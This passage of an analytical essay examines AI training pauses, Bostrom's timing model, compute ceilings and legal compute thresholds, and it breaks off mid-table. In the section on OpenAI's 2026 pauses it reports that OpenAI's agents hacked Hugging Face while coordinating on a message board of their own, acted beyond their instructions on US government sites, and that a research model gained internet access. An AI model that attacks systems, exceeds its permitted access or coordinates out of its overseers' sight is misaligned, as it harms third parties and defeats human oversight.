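Critics also worried that a pause would create an overhang, a stock of unused hardware and methods that produces a sudden jump when the pause ends. After six months, the extra jump would have been about 3.5-fold, which is modest by the standards of the field, since GPT-4 took more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. After two years at the same rates, it would have been about 160-fold, and the objection would have been serious.

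A related worry is that rivals might not pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a country that halts while a follower six months behind continues at full speed. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. But if both sides pause, compute keeps growing, so a secret breakout becomes quicker. After 24 months of pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. In Gan's example, an agreement that both countries would keep voluntarily can last until month 18.9. These figures describe a hypothetical later stage, when AI can automate the engineering of AI, and are not estimates for 2023. They do suggest that a short pause avoids most of the problems of a long one.

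### What could researchers have done in six months?

Mowshowitz gives safety testing as an example of the work that needed doing. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model might be dangerous if it acted on its own. The version OpenAI released was substantially more capable than the one tested, and within two weeks OpenAI had connected it to plug-ins, which let it use outside services. Researchers could have used GPT-4 itself to design a better test, and Mowshowitz estimated that running one would cost a tiny fraction of what training did.

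Another, simpler reason for a pause was to give academics time to finish their research. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*, Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, was puzzled by the choice of six months until a colleague explained why he had signed the letter. Academics had written papers on ChatGPT's safety problems, and GPT-4 made the papers obsolete a few months later. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough to get papers into conferences. The colleague had a point, because outside researchers can hardly evaluate a system if its maker replaces it before they finish.

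Some of the work planned for the pause went ahead without one. Anthropic made a commitment triggered by model capabilities in September 2023, when the six months would have ended, and the US reporting requirement followed in October. A pause might still have produced something stronger or more widely shared.

Nobody in 2023 had a method that could establish safety beyond reasonable doubt for GPT-4, let alone for a stronger system. Some of the most important later methods also required models that didn't exist yet. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. This monitoring became a central safety tool only after developers had trained models to reason at length. Researchers working on GPT-4 could have studied little more than a crude version of it.

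### Precedent, triggers and credibility

Since the direct effect would have been small, the best case for the pause is that it would have made later pauses easier. Mowshowitz supported it almost entirely on those grounds. Laboratories that had once stopped together would know it was possible, and the biggest obstacle to cooperation is often that nobody believes others will join in. He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that people who want coordination later should practise it while it still seems too early, and pointed to the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on limits for recombinant DNA research.

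Aaronson wanted a rationale that specified when to stop and when to start again. He asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, what evidence would show that it was safe to resume, and whether the same argument would have stopped the printing press. He noted that Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite halt, could answer these questions consistently, while many signatories could not, particularly those who had recently been calling GPT unimpressive. Aaronson said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to change his mind.

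The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different kinds of pause. A pause held as a rehearsal needs an end date but no evidence of danger, while one meant to prevent a catastrophe needs a test for when to end it. The signatories asked for something of both kinds in their letter.

The argument against rehearsing a pause is that it can erode trust. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire. The first is that it comes too early, so people conclude it was pointless and refuse the next one, when it would have helped. He adds that calls for a pause can do similar damage even if everyone ignores them, because those who gave the warnings lose credibility when no catastrophe follows.

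Only the second of these claims has been tested. Laboratories ignored the call in 2023, and no catastrophe followed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, so the unheeded warning evidently had not stopped people from raising the idea. President Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI, but he gave the race with China as his reason. How people would have reacted to an actual pause followed by six uneventful months remains a guess. The argument from precedent is also untested, because the laboratories have yet to carry out a joint pause that outsiders can verify.

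### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's paper also contains the most explicit attempt to calculate when waiting is worthwhile. The calculation concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It counts only the interests of people alive today, and most of the results depend on this person-affecting assumption.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400 years, while a failed one would kill everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if

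(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The next version allows waiting. Safety work reduces the risk while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If p₀ is the risk today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

where m₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a success. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then, the chance that the launch succeeds and the years gained if it does. The best waiting time is

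t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose the risk today is 20 per cent. If safety work halves it every year, the best wait is 2.6 years, and the risk at launch is down to 3.4 per cent. If safety work removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait is eight months, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. The longest waits come from a high initial risk combined with fairly slow progress.

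Bostrom compares early and late pauses by letting the rate of safety progress vary. Before a launchable system exists, researchers can only work on weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research, so progress is rapid for a few months and then slows as the easier problems run out. In one of his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 5 per cent a year before the system exists, 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months afterwards, and 25 per cent a year for the following year. A six-month pause before the system exists would reduce a 20 per cent risk to 19.5 per cent, while one immediately afterwards would reduce it to 13.2 per cent, a reduction more than 13 times as large.

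In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best course is to speed up development until a system could be launched, and then pause. By that reasoning, a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake. He also models repeated safety tests and finds that launching only when the results are good works better than any fixed delay.

Many readers rejected the person-affecting view that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts from. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and reduces people's preferences to their own well-being. He would also require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not mention. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on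 a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it worth working out as one part of a more complicated ethics.

These objections affect how long a pause should last more than when it should happen. If future generations count, each year of delay matters relatively less and longer pauses become reasonable, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. But a month of work on the real system would still reduce the risk more than a month on its predecessors, regardless of whose lives count. That conclusion depends on the assumed rates, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

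Gan's model gives a reason not to pause too late, because risk builds up throughout development and a late pause cannot undo the risks a laboratory has already taken. Bostrom, by contrast, places all the danger in a single launch. In one of Gan's policies, a laboratory does only safety research at first and then follows its normal development path. Compute quadruples each year in this scenario, so after a one-year delay the same path takes an eighth of the laboratory's compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. In one version, this reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. But the model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, so even this argument for pausing early does not apply to a pause in 2023.

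### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

Three years later OpenAI did halt some of its training, twice, in response to things that had gone wrong. The first halt followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built a message board to coordinate, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not seem to have known what they were doing. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks. It also extended the close monitoring it had previously reserved for its highest-risk work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

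OpenAI announced the second halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reports that in one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, attributes the halt to a research model that had gained limited internet access, and dates it from 20 September to 1 October.

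| | Proposal of March 2023 | OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Forecast of dangerous successors to GPT-4 | Agents hacked another company | Research model gained internet access |
| Who stops | All laboratories | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Length | At least six months | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Safety work | Shared protocols with outside audits | Wider monitoring of agents | Training without live internet access |

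The pauses of 2026 were much shorter partly because the engineers had records of the incident, the model that caused it and a specific fault to correct. Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive in roughly this situation. OpenAI paused after incidents far less serious than the tragedy Aaronson had in mind in 2023, so a company can evidently set a lower trigger for pausing. But any rule that waits for an incident works only if the first one is survivable and somebody notices it. These pauses also bound only OpenAI, which judged for itself when it had done enough.

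### Who has to act to end a pause

A pause with a fixed end date lapses unless somebody extends it, whereas a moratorium continues until somebody lifts it. If the forecast of danger is wrong, the pause delays development by a known number of months, while the moratorium delays it until the person in charge is satisfied. If the forecast is right, the pause may expire while the danger remains.

The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. They also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, worried most about the second requirement, because such a heavy burden of proof would be close to a ban. Alexis Hunt, commenting on Aaronson's post, suggested 18 months, which would give a government time to write rules while still forcing it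 to do so. Hunt argued that too short a deadline leads to repeated extensions.

Bostrom also argues that the risk of a pause lasting too long depends on who imposes it. A leading company can pause to work on safety only until a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can continue after the reasons for it are gone, particularly if it grows out of a broad political movement against AI. A strictly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because it would stop development in every country. He adds that each time a launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait slightly longer.

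OpenAI's two pauses also ended by decision, but the decision was OpenAI's own, and the company was losing time while it waited. A company in that position is unlikely to pause for too long, and the greater danger is that it will restart too soon. The research model gained internet access about a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards.

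## How long would a fixed ceiling on training compute have held back capability?

A ceiling on training compute limits the size of each run but lets developers keep training models. It has no end date, so it can last much longer than a pause. But it weakens as algorithms become more efficient, because developers can train better models every year without exceeding a fixed number of operations.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

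Yudkowsky expected more efficient training algorithms to weaken a fixed ceiling, so in his March 2023 *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he asked for a ceiling that would fall over time. He didn't specify where it should start or how fast it should fall.

In *Taking control*, published in October, Miotti (2023) proposed a global ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which he described as "around the size of ChatGPT". Only a single international consortium could train larger models, and it would also update the ceiling. Miotti, who worked at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, recognised that a ceiling set too high could let somebody build human-level AI outside the consortium, and that one set too low could hold up harmless work.

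The treaty text followed in November 2023, in Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. It bans systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires safeguards for those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times the limit. Because the ban covers possession and use as well as development, a country that signed would have had to take GPT-4 away from people already using it. So this ceiling would have lowered the capability in use, at least at first.

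Under the treaty, governments would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling, on the understanding that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. A future agency would take over the adjustments, and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. But the treaty has no formula or automatic reduction, so the ceiling would stay the same if governments disagreed. As a backstop, the treaty separately bans human-level AI regardless of compute. It defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which a literal reading could leave out of the count.

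The first phase of ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The executive summary gives no compute figure. One commenter objected that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily stop algorithmic progress, and arithmetic supports the objection. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion in 20 years. To hold capability constant, a ceiling that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10¹⁴, which a modern chip can do in under a second. Efficiency can hardly improve that fast for so long, but a falling ceiling still could not sustain a 20-year plan on its own. The plan also bans AI systems that improve other AI systems, though another commenter thought this would be too unpopular to implement.

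### The arithmetic of a fixed ceiling

Suppose that governments had fixed a ceiling C at GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run at the ceiling is worth as much as a run of

C × rᵗ

with the original methods. To match a run K times larger than the ceiling therefore takes ln K / ln r years. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes K about 22.

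Without a ceiling, developers would also have had the better methods, so they would have reached this level sooner than the growth of compute alone suggests. If their largest runs grew 4.5-fold a year, they would have taken ln 22 / ln(4.5r) years, and the delay caused by the ceiling is the difference between the two times. The last column of the table shows how low the ceiling would have to be after three years, C / r³, to keep capability where it was. The rates are those discussed earlier, 3× from pre-training and 16× and 60× from catch-up progress.

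| Efficiency gain per year | Level reached under the ceiling | Level reached without it | Delay | Ceiling needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.8 years | 1.2 years | 19 months | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16× | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 5 months | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60× | 0.75 years | 0.55 years | 2 months | 10²⁰ FLOP |

At the two faster rates a fixed ceiling achieves very little. It is doubtful, though, that those rates would have applied.

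### Which rate applies when nobody may train a larger model?

Under a binding ceiling, the model 22 times larger than GPT-4 would not exist, so nobody could distil it, use it to write or filter training data, or learn from its success which methods work. The catch-up rates of 16× and 60× are therefore relevant if the aim is to stop smaller developers from reproducing GPT-4, which did exist and could be used in these ways. Estimating how far the frontier would rise requires a different rate, the speed at which a fixed amount of compute becomes more useful without help from larger models.

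The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. In one set of experiments, they replaced the newer components of a small modern Transformer one at a time, including the normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. Estimates of progress made by multiplying published improvements are therefore evidently too high.

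In the other set they trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers with four later components reversed, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The modern and retro models improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later components gave about the same advantage at every size. Only the LSTMs fell further behind as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

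- The change from LSTM to Transformer accounts for 352×.
- A correction in 2022 to how developers divide compute between model size and data accounts for 3.7×.
- Improvements that work equally well at any size account for 2.6×.

The product is about 3,360×, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. The first two gains depend on size and together account for the share of nearly 90 per cent mentioned earlier. A developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout might have gained only 20× in total, less than the improvement in hardware over the same years.

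The exact multipliers are sensitive to how the researchers draw the LSTM line, but the two size-dependent gains still make up most of the total when the researchers widen or narrow the gap between the two lines by a quarter. They did not test the effect of better data.

If the result holds, gains from advances like the Transformer would stop growing once training runs reached the ceiling, because those gains grow only as runs get larger. Developers would then depend on better data, smaller improvements that help at any size, and new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially. They add that some good methods look unremarkable in small experiments, so researchers without enough compute might never notice them.

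A February 2026 blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an even lower rate. It estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, probably total less than 10×, or about 30 per cent a year. The writer disclaims any expertise and relies heavily on Gundlach's results, but adds a check based on Nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 at a six-hundredth of the cost, seven years later. The post tentatively attributes 6× of that reduction to cheaper hardware, 2.5× to better use of the chips, 5× to better algorithms and 8× to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year.

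That is close to the earlier figures of 1.6× from Gundlach and 1.9× from Patel and Han. At 1.6× a year, runs at the ceiling would take 6.6 years to match a run 22 times larger, and the delay would be about five years. At 1.3× a year, with no gain from data, they would take nearly 12 years to match it.

### What developers could still have done

All of these slow rates were measured when laboratories could get a better model by buying more chips. Under a ceiling, the same money and talent would have gone into efficiency. Laboratories would have had plenty of compute for that work, because a ceiling on each run does not limit the number of runs. By 2025 a laboratory with access to a site like Microsoft's in Atlanta could have tested dozens of new methods at the full permitted scale, which nobody could do in 2023. This weakens the argument that a ceiling would keep good methods hidden. GPT-4's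 compute is also about 1,600 times the level to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so size-dependent gains had ample room to appear below it. Their argument is stronger for a ceiling of 10²² than for one of 2 × 10²⁵.

Much of the research needs far less compute than such a ceiling would allow. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. However, practitioners report that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones.

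Reasoning training is the hardest development for defenders of a fixed ceiling to answer, because it needed so little extra training compute that a ceiling at GPT-4's level would hardly have restricted it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about 10× in pre-training compute, at a much higher cost per answer. That would cut the 22-fold gap to 2.2-fold at once, and ordinary progress would close the rest in 1.7 years at 1.6× a year or three years at 1.3×. Since o1 appeared about 18 months after GPT-4, the ceiling would have barely delayed this level of capability at the faster rate.

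MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's, and describes the model as near the frontier. A ceiling at GPT-4's level would have permitted R1. Miotti's ceiling of 10²⁴ would have ruled it out, though not by a wide margin. R1 is imperfect evidence of what could be built under a ceiling, because larger models existed when it was developed and their outputs were all over the internet.

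On this evidence, a ceiling fixed at GPT-4's compute in March 2023 would have delayed the equivalent of a run with 22 times as much compute by between a few months and about five years. The lower half of that range is more plausible, because the five-year figure assumes that nothing like reasoning training came along. But such a breakthrough closes the gap only once, and then the ceiling limits developers again. To reach the next 22-fold step, developers under the ceiling would need about eight years in all at 1.6× a year, even with the gain from reasoning, while developers without a ceiling would need about two. The longer a fixed ceiling stayed in place, the more it would hold back capability, provided that efficiency kept improving slowly.

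### The price of lowering the ceiling

Lowering the ceiling every year, as Yudkowsky wanted, would offset efficiency gains, but it would also subject more people to the law each year. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run of GPT-4's size would cost about $20 million at the same prices. Few organisations could spend that much on a single run. If governments started with a ceiling at that size and lowered it to offset efficiency gains of 16× a year, it would stand at 5 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years. A run of that size costs about $5,000, or two months on a single H100, so the law would by then apply to university groups, small companies and determined hobbyists. The ceiling would also be below 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's own scheme begins even to monitor runs, a threshold chosen partly so that hobbyists do not cross it by accident.

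A falling ceiling also depends on a forecast of how fast efficiency will grow. If governments lower the ceiling by 16× a year and efficiency grows by only 3× a year, then after three years the largest permitted run has about 1/150 of the original's effective compute, and capability is pushed back a long way. If those rates are reversed, it has about 150 times the original's effective compute, and the law has failed to contain capability. An annual review would catch such errors sooner if reviewers could measure efficiency more precisely than researchers have so far.

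A ceiling also deprives everyone of whatever larger models would have done for them. Aguirre (2023), who proposed hard limits on compute for running models as well as training them, argued that research and industry could turn to narrow and general-purpose AI that people can control. MIRI is blunter, and accepts that too low a limit would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". But it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. By late 2026, developers had trained models with far more compute than GPT-4 without causing the kind of disaster that supporters of a ceiling feared. A ceiling adopted in 2023 would therefore have deprived people of several years of better models without, so far, preventing any such disaster. It might still have been a reasonable precaution in 2023 for someone who thought the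 danger was close enough.

### Later proposals restrict research as well

In 2025 MIRI published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The ceiling is the same as Miotti's. It was a twentieth of the largest known run in 2023 and less than a four-hundredth by 2025. But it also allowed more capable models than it would have in 2023, because two years of efficiency gains at even 3× a year let 10²⁴ FLOP do what had previously taken nine times as much compute. MIRI expected another year or two to pass before any agreement took effect. It calls the choice of ceiling a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, would not be enough for superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also presents many of its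 numbers as best guesses.

Not every later proposal set a low limit. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* suggests 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model, with an agency that could lower the limits as algorithms improve or raise them if that proved safe. Its more original contribution is to count every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the compute behind any AI-generated training data, traced back to the point where a person changed the material significantly. The total for a small model distilled from a large one would therefore include the large one's compute. This would account for distillation far better than counting only the final run, as long as developers knew where their data came from.

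The larger change in MIRI's agreement is that it tries to slow r as well as limit C. Monitors would check that permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP used only algorithms that existed before the agreement, and governments would prohibit some kinds of research on making AI more capable. Scher, who works at MIRI, defends this by arguing that progress comes from compute, data and algorithms, so controlling compute alone would let progress in the other two continue. He guesses that criminalising such research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

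If efficiency gains fell in proportion to research effort, cutting that effort to 10 per cent would slow the gains from 16× a year to 1.3×, and a 22-fold gap would take 11 years to close instead of about one. The real effect would probably be smaller, since the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of the research, possibly all of it, by the time any agreement is in force. These systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. Half of the innovations he cites needed no more than eight chips' worth of computing, which he thinks is too little to detect reliably. Governments would also be punishing people for ordinary computer science, which is much more intrusive than limiting the size of a few companies' largest training runs.

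## Did the compute thresholds written into law catch the right models?

A compute threshold is milder than a ceiling because developers may still train models of any size, but above a set number of operations they take on legal duties such as reporting and testing. If lawmakers choose the wrong number, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, or officials don't hear about a model they should have known about. Three thresholds reached a signature or a final vote in 2023 and 2024: those in US Executive Order 14110, the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047.

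### The US order

The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as genomes and proteins. Companies had to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on such models, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) regard these duties as mostly a good use of a threshold.

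According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the order was aimed at models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. This aim does not explain why the number was 10²⁶. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification for the chosen number in any policy with a compute threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could revise the criteria without going to Congress, but had not changed the number when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

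A month later, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists it as the first model estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The main threshold therefore covered no publicly known model released while the order was in force. The biological threshold covered one, the protein model ESM3. The start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024 that it had trained ESM3 with about 10²⁴ operations, ten times that threshold.

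Counting only released models slightly understates the order's reach, because it also covered planned runs. Large training runs usually take two to four months, so xAI was almost certainly training Grok-3 while the order still applied, and should have reported it. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the government did not publish what companies had told it. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalised it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is generally sceptical of thresholds but accepts this one as a plausible first draft, since it was mainly meant to get four leading companies to talk to the federal government about their plans. The exact number hardly mattered for that purpose, as long as those companies expected to cross it.

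It mattered more for learning about particular models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra training that turned it into o1 probably added less than a tenth, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁵. Reasoning models were perhaps the most important technical change of those 15 months, and o1 probably used less than half the compute needed to reach the threshold.

### The EU's AI Act

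Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

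A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below it. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that leaves the rest of the Act unchanged.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lawmakers probably chose 10²⁵ to capture models as good as the best of the time. GPT-4 had used about twice that much compute in training. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, so the threshold did cover the companies it was meant to cover. It also covered an in-house model of the oil company Aramco and two models from Inflection, which by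 2025 were far from the frontier.

Epoch AI describes only nine of the 33 compute estimates on the list as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it could not rule out that another 22 models belong on it. A regulator without inside information would have similar trouble estimating compute, so the Act relies heavily on companies to notify the Commission.

The list also does not exactly match the models the Act regulates. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, point out that the Act does not cover models offered only outside the EU, and that video generators such as OpenAI's Sora may not count as general-purpose. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases, which public lists leave out.

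The clearest false negative is DeepSeek-R1, which was released on the day Trump revoked the US order. It was near the frontier but had used less than half the operations set by the EU threshold. OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the threshold too. The Commission can still designate such models, but only if officials notice them and have time to examine them.

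Regulators may not have enough time to evaluate every model above a fixed compute threshold, because the number of such models grows every year. The unit that evaluates models in the European Commission's AI Office had 36 staff shortly before enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety across the whole office.

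| Models covered | Known in April 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027; 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | – | 14 to 16 new models a year |

The forecast for the start of 2027 comes from Epoch AI, whose pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for AI investment give about 10 and 80 models. The others come from Kumar and Manning, who used the same database of notable models but first projected total computing capacity and then divided it among models of different sizes. Both methods miss many smaller models. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10²⁵ for three dates up to August 2026, and their uncertainty intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide for a regulator to decide how many staff to hire.

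Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April, tens more models were about to cross the threshold, and both experts and EU governments had asked for a change, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave 10²⁵ as the number in force in September. The Act had allowed the threshold to be updated from the start, but nearly three years after lawmakers settled on the number, nobody had used that power.

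### California's bill and its successor

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms" such as attacks with mass casualties. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

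If the bill had become law, it would have covered two of the models on Epoch AI's list by mid-2025: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. At the price MIRI assumes, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million, so the bill's compute and cost conditions nearly coincided at first. As chips became cheaper, the cost condition would have slowly raised the amount of compute a model needed to qualify, without any official decision. If the price of an operation halved, for example, $100 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model the size of Claude Opus 4 would no longer qualify.

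SB 1047 also treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of that threshold. Even if GPT-4o had been large enough to be covered, o1 probably wouldn't have counted as a new model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people used a model in risky settings.

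Within four months DeepSeek had released R1, trained with a twenty-fifth of SB 1047's compute threshold, so Newsom was right that a model can be highly capable without being very large. But the incidents that most alarmed officials in 2026 involved companies that are among the biggest spenders on compute. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the question to the Commission about its safety staff. A small model could still be dangerous, but these incidents suggest that size helps a regulator decide where to look first. The point about specialised models is an argument for a lower threshold in certain fields, like the one for biology in the US order, which California's drafters could have copied.

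A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law drops the $100 million condition and instead applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework. The law also requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers, but it drops the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Newsom evidently found size acceptable as a trigger once the duties were lighter. From 2027 a state department will recommend updates to the definitions each year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

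### Should a threshold rise or fall?

The advice to raise the EU threshold seems to conflict with the evidence on algorithmic efficiency. If developers need less compute every year for the same capability, a regulator might expect to lower the threshold. Whether the EU should raise or lower it depends on its purpose, which Erben and colleagues list among the questions the EU has yet to settle.

A threshold aimed at the frontier picks out the most advanced models of the day, so that officials can learn what is coming. It has to rise as the largest training runs grow. A threshold aimed at a fixed level of danger picks out every model that could, say, guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It has to fall as efficiency improves. If T₀ is the original number, g the yearly growth of the largest runs and r the yearly gain in efficiency, then after t years

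frontier threshold = T₀ × gᵗ

danger threshold = T₀ / rᵗ

EU lawmakers agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. The next table shows where three years of either adjustment would have taken it.

| Aim | Yearly change | Threshold in December 2026 |
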